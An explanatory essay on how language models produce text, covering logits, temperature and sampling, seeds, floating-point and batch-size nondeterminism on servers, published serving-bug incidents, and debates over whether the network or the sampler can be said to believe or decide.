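# Where randomness lives in a language model: the network, the draw and the question of what thinks

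## How a language model turns a prompt into a word

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It has two parts. The first is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses a huge collection of fixed numbers called weights. The network takes in the text so far and returns a score for every piece that could come next. The second part is a short procedure called the sampler, which uses those scores, and usually a random number, to pick one piece. The program adds that piece to the text, and both parts run again.

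People who use language models talk about what a model believes or why it decided on an answer. But each answer depends on both a network and a random draw, so it is not obvious what such talk refers to. The same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, even though the network has not changed. Following a single step of the process closely makes this difficulty easier to see.

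### From the prompt to the scores

The network operates on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual length of that list at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network's context is all the tokens it has before it at a given moment, including the user's question, any instructions the provider put in front of that question, documents or search results, and whatever the model has already written in its reply.

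A forward pass is one run of the network from a context to a set of scores. Each token enters as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors go through many layers of arithmetic. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each position's vector a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. By the last layer, the vector at the final position depends on the whole context, and the network computes the scores for the next token from that vector.

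Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, write this last step as

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where $h$ is the final vector, $w_i$ is a vector that training has attached to token $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant for that token. The product is large when the two vectors line up. In their toy case, a customer-service program with a vocabulary of four actions, $h$ is (1.0, 0.5). The action "look up the order" has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and no constant, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The action "deny the request" has the vector (−1.0, 0.0) and scores −1.0. A real network does the same sum for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these raw scores logits.

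Up to this point the program has used no random numbers. Training sometimes involves deliberate randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but standard practice disables it once the model is in use. Nor does a standard forward pass try out several lines of thought and select one. Hydari and Iqbal are firm on this: given the same tokens and weights, the pass runs the same layers in the same order. Some recent models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, which can look like a choice, but the network computes that route from its input without a random draw. (In a commercial service, hardware and other users' requests can shift the logits slightly. That variation has a different origin from the draw.)

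### From the scores to one token

Logits are not probabilities. Some are negative, and they do not add up to one. The softmax function deals with both problems by raising the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A setting called the temperature, $T$, divides the logits first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary, and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Together, the $p_i$ form the next-token distribution.

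Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only three tokens, with invented logits of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At temperature 1, raising $e$ to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table shows the same calculation at two other temperatures, and the next paragraph explains its last column.

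| Temperature | Canberra (logit 2) | Sydney (logit 1) | Melbourne (logit 0) | Token for the random number 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Canberra |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | Sydney |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | Sydney |

(Because of rounding, some rows add up to slightly more than one.)

To make a draw, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, Canberra covers the stretch from 0 to 0.67, Sydney the stretch from 0.67 to 0.91, and Melbourne the rest. A pseudorandom generator, an ordinary program whose output looks random, supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the sampler takes the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.7, the text reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney". At temperature 0.5, Canberra's stretch reaches 0.87, so the same 0.7 gives Canberra.

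Temperature changes how much a lead in logits affects the tokens' relative probabilities, but never their ranking. A lead of one point makes a token 2.7 times as probable as its rival at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and only 1.6 times at 2. The random number is unrelated to Australia. It does not favour Sydney, because the order of the tokens along the line is a convention of the code. If Melbourne came first and Canberra last, 0.7 at temperature 1 would give Canberra.

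Programmers can restrict the random draw or skip it. Greedy decoding skips it by always taking the most probable token. This is also called temperature zero, although the temperature formula would then divide by zero, so software has to treat the setting as a special case. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number of candidates varies from step to step.

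In the Australian example at temperature 1, top-k with $k$ = 2 removes Melbourne and raises Canberra's probability from 0.67 to 0.73. The random number 0.7, which gave Sydney before, now gives Canberra, so removing Melbourne changes the result even though 0.7 would not have selected Melbourne.

These settings have a large effect on the text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the paper that introduced top-p, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations going and looks for the most probable one overall, the model got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. With draws from the full distribution, the same network produced nonsense about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

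They found that the loops reinforce themselves, because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs in the context. They traced the nonsense to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together have a substantial probability. If 50,000 tokens had a probability of one in a million each, one draw in twenty would land on one of them, and a passage of a hundred tokens would contain about five. Each of these then becomes part of the context for every later token.

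*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) had already used top-k as a remedy, drawing from the ten most likely words at each step because a very unlikely word can damage all that follows. Holtzman and colleagues point out that some contexts leave hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two, which top-p adapts to and a fixed $k$ does not. Their experiment used GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, so it is poor evidence of how often a current model would loop or ramble. It does show that changing only the sampler can make the difference between sense and gibberish.

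Providers still adjust these settings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors when a model uses external software (*Release Notes*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models.

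### One token after another

The program appends the token to the context, and the network runs again. If the draw produced Sydney, the network computes the next logits from a context that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the continuation may well describe the harbour. The random number affects later steps only through the token it selected. This repeats until the sampler selects a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

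The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible passages of twenty tokens, so the system never lists the candidate sentences and compares them. Instead, it scores possible next tokens and builds the text one token at a time. Models that write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text that comes before the answer, produce that text in the same way, so the final answer may come after hundreds or thousands of draws.

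A different draw often changes only the wording, but it can also change what the system does. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, the four logits at temperature 1 give a probability of 0.64 to looking up the order, 0.20 to escalating the case, 0.14 to asking for clarification and 0.02 to denying the request. With the same customer, message and network, about one run in five escalates the case and one in fifty denies the request. In practice, the name of an action usually spans several tokens, so the runs diverge at the first token that differs. Once the program carries out the action, the reply from the order database or the customer also enters the context, and the runs diverge further.

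### The draw as a function of two inputs

It is natural to say that the sampler acts at random, but a more exact description is available. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, a short note on what it would take for a language model to simulate a coin, writes the sampler as

$$\text{Sample}: P(V) \times [0,1] \to V$$

The first input is a probability distribution over the vocabulary $V$, the second is a number between 0 and 1, and the output is a token. All the randomness sits in the second input. Given both inputs, the function is as predictable as addition: the distribution 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 and the number 0.7 give the second token every time. Top-k and top-p fit the same description, and greedy decoding is the case in which the function ignores its second input. Beam search does not fit so neatly, since it works on whole sequences. The token at position $i$ is then

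$$w_i = \text{Sample}\big(P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}),\; r_i\big)$$

with a fresh random number $r_i$ at each step. Simmons treats the prompt and the random numbers alike as inputs that reach the model from outside. They differ in who can set them. The user writes the prompt but has no control over the numbers.

Hydari and Iqbal extend the idea to a whole reply, $Y$. Leaving out their subscripts, they write

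$$Y = D\big(P(\cdot \mid S),\, R\big)$$

where $S$ is the state of the system, from which the program builds the context, $P$ stands for the network's probabilities, $D$ for the decoding procedure with its settings, and $R$ for the state of the pseudorandom generator. As long as $R$ is open, $Y$ is a sample from a distribution. Once $R$ has a value, $Y$ follows from its inputs.

The seed is a number that sets $R$ at the start and fixes every later number the generator gives. With a fixed seed, exact arithmetic and the same context, the whole run is therefore determined. To see why, suppose two copies of a network have the same context and the same generator state. Equal contexts give equal logits, and so equal probabilities. Equal generator states give the same random number, so both copies choose the same token. Both append it, so their contexts are still equal, and both generators have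 advanced by one number, so their states are equal too. The same argument then applies to each later token until the text ends.

Hydari and Iqbal supply a script with the proof. It loads GPT-2 twice, starts two separate random number generators from the same seed and draws forty tokens from each copy at temperature 0.8, choosing from the fifty most likely candidates. Under the conditions they specify (an ordinary processor, the same software versions, one token at a time), the two copies should produce identical text even though sampling is on. A second script draws ten times in a row from one copy at a very high temperature, without changing the prompt. The tokens will usually differ because each draw uses the next number from the generator. Resetting the generator to its seed should reproduce the same ten tokens.

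The draw is "random" only in the sense that nobody can predict it without knowing the state of the generator, and that it is unrelated to the subject of the text. It is as mechanical as the forward pass. The condition about exact arithmetic is hard to meet outside a demonstration like this, and Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

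Simmons agrees with Hydari and Iqbal on every step of this mechanism, but they use the word "model" differently. For Simmons, a language model is the distribution paired with the sampling function. Hydari and Iqbal reserve the word for the part that computes the scores, and they call it imprecise to describe a model as inherently random, since the same model can run with or without a draw. By Simmons's definition, the model wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney. By Hydari and Iqbal's, the model put Canberra well ahead and the decoding procedure wrote Sydney. The arithmetic doesn't determine which description is right, and the two suggest different answers about what the system took the capital to be. The sampler, not the network, picks every word, and it has no information about Australia or any other subject beyond a list of probabilities. It remains an open question which of them,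 if either, believes or decides anything.

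## Why the same prompt can give different text even with the draw switched off

Two copies of a network with the same context and the same generator state write the same text if they do exactly the same arithmetic, but on a busy server they often don't. Someone who sets the temperature to zero can send the same prompt ten times and still get several different replies, even though no random numbers are used. The variation comes from rounding and from a feature of servers that users cannot see.

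### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the resulting rounding error with a three-digit format. Adding 1230 and 23.4 should give 1253.4, but the format stores the sum as 1.25 × 10³, or 1250, and loses the remaining 3.4.

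What disappears depends on the order of the additions. With the numbers that the programming language Python uses by default,

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that their sum rounds to 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. Another example in the post uses eight numbers, four of them the negatives of the other four, so the true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

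A forward pass consists largely of long sums. Each output of a matrix multiplication sums many products, often thousands, and attention adds up contributions from every earlier token. The weights determine which numbers go into a sum, but not the order in which the hardware adds them.

The rounding is also much coarser than in Python, because servers usually run language models in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. BF16, a common choice, keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1, compared with ten in FP16 and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to exactly 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). Between 16 and 32, BF16 can only represent multiples of 0.125, so it rounds a logit of 20.1 to 20.125.

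### From a rounding error to a different reply

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the largest logit. An error of an eighth in the logits can therefore change the choice when the top two tokens are almost level, but not when the leading token is two points ahead.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a swap. One model answered the same question in two set-ups, both with greedy decoding, and the replies matched up to a certain position. At that position, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In logits, "know" led by about 0.125 in the first run, and the two words were practically tied in the second. A gap of 0.125 is one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32, so if the logits were of that size, a single rounding step separated the two runs.

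One reply continued with "know" and the other with "have". From then on their contexts differed, just as they do when two draws pick different tokens. So a rounding error can change the rest of a reply by swapping the top two tokens once, even if the error never grows.

### Thread order or batch size

People usually attribute the changing order to parallel hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at the same time. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish. Yuan and colleagues explain their own results this way, saying that thread scheduling determines the order. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, writes that he had believed this explanation too, "like many others".

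Thinking Machines tested this idea by multiplying the same two matrices of BF16 numbers on a GPU 1,000 times. The result was identical every time, down to the last digit, even though the calculation ran in parallel and involved a lot of rounding. The order in which cores finish affects the result only when they add directly into a shared total, and no operation in an ordinary forward pass does this. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, either give each core a complete sum of its own or split a sum into parts, such as 100 numbers into five groups of 20, and combine the subtotals in a fixed order.

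Servers collect requests from many users into a batch and compute them together, which makes better use of the hardware. The size of the batch affects how a kernel splits up the work. With a large batch, it can keep every core busy by giving each one a different request. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. Most kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can change with the size of its batch. In the post's demonstration, multiplying only the first row of a matrix gives a different answer from multiplying the whole matrix and taking the first row of the result, though each answer is exactly the same on every run.

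Attention has another version of this problem. Servers store intermediate results for the tokens they have already processed to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32, with 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it produces five subtotals, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it produces four.

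The server as a whole is predictable, because the same requests in the same batches give the same replies. But a single user can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment, and that number sets the batch size. The other requests affect only the shape of the calculation, and no text leaks from one request to another. Thinking Machines adds that servers built on ordinary processors, or on Google's TPU chips, vary for the same reason.

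A later experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) directly supports the batch explanation. Each text went through a model twice alone and then in a batch. The top token never changed between the two solo runs, but it did change in the batch. If the order in which cores finish were the main cause, the solo runs should have differed too.

### A thousand replies about Richard Feynman

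Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. That split produced only two groups, so the other differences among the 80 texts must have arisen at later near-ties.

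The company then replaced the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and one normalisation step with batch-invariant versions, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. This is better evidence than the argument from kernel design, because changing the suspected cause removed the whole effect. The figure of 80 is less informative because it comes from one prompt and one model, and different server traffic could have given a different number.

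Batch invariance slows the model down, because a kernel can no longer split each sum in whichever way is fastest. On a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, a single GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with the standard serving software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising it. Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeated the diagnosis and reported batch-invariant kernels in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Exact repetition also matters for reinforcement learning, where the numbers computed in training should match those computed when the model generated the text.

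### How far scores and probabilities move

The mechanism that harmlessly changed the wording about Feynman's birthplace can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models of seven or eight billion weights on mathematics and programming tests in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the models under greedy decoding. The first writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and the second answers more directly.

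| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The largest figure, nine points on AIME 2024, is easy to misread because this school mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model varied by about one point. Still, two models in a published comparison often differ by only a point or two, and many researchers report a single greedy run.

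The lengths of the replies varied far more. On AIME in BF16, the reasoning model's answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the set-ups, against 211 for the other model. Part of that gap is due to the token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. A long chain of thought also contains more steps at which the two leading tokens can swap places, and Yuan and colleagues found that the reasoning models' two leading candidates were often almost equally likely.

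FP32 nearly removed the variation without fixing the order of operations. It makes each rounding error about 65,000 times smaller than in BF16, so many fewer near-ties are close enough to swap. Running everything in FP32 takes more memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and calculating in FP32 as a compromise. Their data do not show that thread order, rather than batch size, is the cause, because each change of set-up can also change how the kernels split their sums.

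Near-ties matter less when the draw is on, because the sampler uses all the probabilities, not only the top one. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, therefore measured the probabilities. They ran questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 alongside other randomly chosen questions. They used four models of 8 to 12 billion weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei chip. They compared the runs only up to the first token where any run diverged, so that the contexts were always the same.

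About 90% of the probabilities recorded for the ten leading tokens changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 0.1 to 0.9. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed on any model or chip tested.

The logits varied by similar amounts across the range, so the difference arises in the softmax function. With only two candidate tokens, adding 0.1 to one logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but raises 0.99 only to 0.991. Rounding therefore has most effect where no token has a probability close to 1. Canberra's 0.67 in the Australian example is in the sensitive band, so the end of its stretch on the line from 0 to 1 would shift a little between runs. If the random number fell close to that end, the same seed could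 give Canberra in one run and Sydney in the next. Unlike a change of temperature, rounding can also reverse the order of the tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether larger batches increase the variation. Fu and colleagues found that it grew with batch size on every model and chip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the batch from 2 to 64 and found that the typical error changed by only 3%, with identical statistics for 16, 32 and 64. Fu and colleagues changed the neighbouring prompts from run to run, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared fixed-length texts alone and in a batch. Neighbours of different lengths can change the shape of the calculation even when the batch size stays the same. This might explain the disagreement, but neither experiment tested it.

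### Stable activity, unstable tokens

Rounding affects every layer of the network, so it could in principle disturb what the network represents about a text before any token comes out. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models of four to eight billion weights to tell whether a film review was positive or whether a text message was spam. Each probe was trained under one set-up and then used under others.

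In BF16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts, and the twentieth token differed for 25%. For FP16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. FP32 showed no differences in 5,610 comparisons per model. The same batch-size change in BF16 reversed only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts based on the prompt, about a fifteenth of the rate for first tokens.

Khatri's explanation is that the two decisions have different margins. A probe sorts texts into two well-separated classes, while the top token has to outscore some 100,000 others and often scores only slightly above the next one. The errors grew by only about 1% per layer. Across all the changes of set-up, 0.15% of the probe's verdicts at the twentieth token changed when the two runs had written the same tokens, and 12.9% changed when they had not. So the network's activity was almost the same in both runs until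 they picked different tokens, and diverged substantially only after that.

The tests used small models, batches of at most 16 and two easy classification tasks. Khatri expects the probes that companies use to catch misuse to be more sensitive, because they work on harder cases with narrower margins.

### Training the near-ties away

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make replies more stable by training the network to produce fewer near-ties. They first confirmed that near-ties were where the top token changed. In 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model in FP16, a batch of 32 changed the top token 62 times, always where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of the steps had a gap that small.

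They then fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty on small gaps:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\big)$$

$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the two largest logits, $m$ is the gap the trainers want between them and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gap exceeds $m$. The trainers set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding errors, because an error of that percentile's size can lower the largest logit while another raises the second largest by the same amount. The penalty trains the network to widen the lead of whichever token it already ranks first, whether or not that token is correct.

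On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed between solo and batched runs after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 38.1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The number of changed tokens fell from 197 to 128, and accuracy fell from 35.94% to 33.06%. Without the penalty, about one step in 150 changed, which is enough to alter more than half of all answers when an answer is about 120 tokens long.

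The remaining swaps had the same median gap, 0.125, with and without the penalty, because training hadn't changed the hardware's rounding errors. The penalty also gave no gain on other kinds of text. The experiment shows that the number of near-ties depends on the weights, while the machine determines the size of the rounding errors that resolve them. The models had at most about half a billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would affect a large one.

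With texts of 512 tokens, one model showed no variation at any batch size. With texts of 384 tokens, about half of its steps varied in batches of 8 and 16, but none did in batches of 32. A server's output can therefore be perfectly repeatable in one test and vary when the prompt is slightly shorter.

### When the serving software was wrong

Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the network has scored the top candidates almost equally. Faults in the serving software can have much larger effects, and two companies have published accounts of such faults.

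On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began writing nonsense, including nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), attributes this to an update that introduced a bug in the step that chooses the numbers standing for tokens, with inference kernels giving incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. The service was working normally again about seven and a half hours after OpenAI opened its investigation.

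The report does not mention the weights, and an overnight repair suggests the fault was in software. The first description suggests the sampler failed, but kernels also carry out the forward pass, so the logits may have been wrong before they reached the sampler.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped between August and early September 2025 in the systems that serve Claude. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer contexts, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, on Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer.

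The third fault was in the picking step itself and was older than the other two. To apply top-p, the sampler has to rank the tokens by probability, which is slow for a model spread over dozens of chips. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The network's probabilities were in BF16, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some of the operations to FP32. Two parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens highest, which removed the most probable token from the candidates. Engineers added a workaround.

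On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite that removed the mismatch, and took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. This exposed a separate bug in the approximate top-k routine that the sampler used for speed. The routine should make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault changed with unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k and moved some more operations to FP32.

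Anthropic attributes all three problems to "infrastructure bugs alone". It has an interest in that conclusion, but the repairs are consistent with it. They corrected the routing, reversed a configuration change and introduced a new ranking routine, without changing the weights. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

### The function, its execution and the draw

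People who call a language model random tend to confuse the network as a mathematical function with the computation that approximates it. The function contains no randomness, but nobody computes it exactly. 32-bit floating point (FP32) comes much closer to it than the 16-bit format BF16 does.

A server only approximates that function, and the approximation depends on conditions that a user cannot see or set. Hydari and Iqbal list batch composition, numerical routines, precision, routing and model version, and, for models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks, the load on those sub-networks. Setting a seed usually cannot remove this variation from a commercial service, though people who run their own servers can control some of it. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish it from variation in what the program puts into the context. If a search returns different documents, or the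 program retrieves a different memory, the network gets a different input, so the call is not a repetition.

The draw is random by design and follows the network's probabilities, but variation in execution does not follow them. In the Feynman test, rounding could swap "Queens" and "New York" only if the network scored them almost equally, so a draw at temperature 1 would have chosen them about equally often. The actual split was 992 to 8, which reflects the server's traffic during the test and not how strongly the network favoured either token.

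## The view that only the network thinks

When a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its opinion could be either the word it wrote or the probabilities that word was drawn from. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, holds that it is the probabilities. In an online exchange, he argued that a model never produces a response, only a prediction of the next one, and that picking a token afterwards is "outside the LLM's purview".

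His argument depends on what a spread-out prediction means. Suppose a network is reading an unsigned forum comment that either Branwen or another member might have written. Knowing the author helps to predict the next word, so training favours a network that keeps an internal estimate of who is writing and refines it as the text goes on. If the estimate is 80% for Branwen, who would write "whilst" at this point 10% of the time, and 20% for the other member, who would write it 60% of the time, the best probability for "whilst" is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, although neither of them uses the word at that rate. The figure combines the two people's habits with the network's uncertainty about which of them is writing, an uncertainty the writer doesn't share.

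Each of those possible authors may be trying to say something. The network only assigns a weight to each of them, without expressing what either one means. The sampler then picks one word from the mixture, using a random number that carries no evidence about the author.

Branwen makes an exception for what a network learns about samplers from its training text, which now includes a good deal written by other models. "A model with a sampler wrote this" is therefore one of the possibilities the network weighs. It has some knowledge of samplers, much as it has knowledge of the weather, but he sees nothing in it that corresponds to the thought "I am now producing a token at such and such a temperature".

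### The laws of physics and the student

A related account, published in 2022 under the pen name janus, supports Branwen only in part. It describes a network trained on prediction as a simulator, a rule for how a text unfolds, something like the laws of physics. The characters in the text, such as a helpful assistant or the villain of a story, are simulacra that evolve according to the rule. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics that governed the pen's movement, and another student can pass under the same laws.

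In the comparison with physics, janus agrees with Branwen that the sampler is outside the network. Prediction training never generates text; people later choose to draw tokens from the predictions and append them to the prompt. But janus's account also needs that loop, because without it there is only a single prediction and no simulation. The account places goals and knowledge mostly in the simulacra. If anything thinks in this picture, the best candidate is a character rather than the network, and every word the character utters has been drawn by the sampler.

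Critics objected that a forward pass probably doesn't work by simulating anybody. A network that continues a hard sum correctly is more likely solving it than imagining a person who solves it. Defenders answered that the claim was only about the text, with the string of tokens as the state of the simulated world and the network supplying the rule for moving from one state to the next. That reading seems right, but it makes the claim modest, since it is compatible with almost any account of what happens inside the network.

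Anthropic has since published a version called the persona selection model, which compares the network to an author or actor with a large repertoire of characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly talk to. This version is more compatible with the network being a thinker, since an author has thoughts that the characters lack. Anthropic offers it as a mental model that has proved useful for predicting behaviour, but that usefulness isn't direct evidence about where the thinking happens.

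### What prediction training rewards

A better argument for the view comes from how the loss is calculated in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict existing text. At each position, the network computes its whole next-token distribution, and the training program looks up the token that came next in the text. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

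Take a context such as "She ordered a cup of", and suppose that only two tokens can follow, "tea" in 70% of cases and "coffee" in 30%. If the network gives "tea" the probability $p$, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = 0.7$. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is the minimum. A network that gives "tea" more than 0.7 gains a little when tea comes but loses more when coffee does. For any number of tokens, the minimum is at their true frequencies. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, because one does best under it by giving one's real probabilities.

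A different score would have a different optimum. Suppose the program drew a token from the network's distribution and scored one point if it matched the text. The average score would be $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which rises until $p$ reaches 1.

| Probability given to "tea" | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average score for a matching draw (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
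| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.70 |

Under log loss, a network that always bets everything on tea does infinitely badly. Under the matching score it does best.

Pretraining uses the log loss and never draws a word from the network's predictions. If the text has "coffee", the next context contains "coffee", however low a probability the network gave it. The temperature is not an input to the network either, so two copies running at 0.5 and 2 compute the same logits from the same context. At the end of pretraining, the network therefore estimates probabilities, but nothing has trained it to prepare for a draw or given it information about how the draw will be made.

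A real network only approaches the optimum, and whether the resulting numbers count as beliefs is a separate question. But the argument shows that, at this stage, someone else adds the sampler to a finished system.

### Learning from its own draws

After pretraining, developers train a network further before releasing it as a chatbot, and much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies by sampling, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The main objection to leaving the sampler out of an account of what thinks is that its draws helped shape the network.

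The usual update, for a drawn token $y_t$ in context $h_t$, is

$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction to change them in to raise the token's probability, and the advantage $A_t$ is the reply's reward minus the average reward of its group. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) uses groups of eight replies to each prompt, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If three of the eight are right, the average is −0.25. The advantage is then 1.25 for every token in a right reply, which pushes the token's probability up, and −0.75 for every token in a wrong reply, which pushes it down. A reply that the sampler did not draw gets no push of its own.

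This changes the best policy. The reward behaves like the last column of the table, so training shifts probability towards whatever tends to win, and a forecast of 0.7 is no longer worth keeping for its own sake. Branwen accepts this, and says that networks tuned this way put nearly all their probability on the top token, while the originals spread it out. He suspects that this makes them worse at planning.

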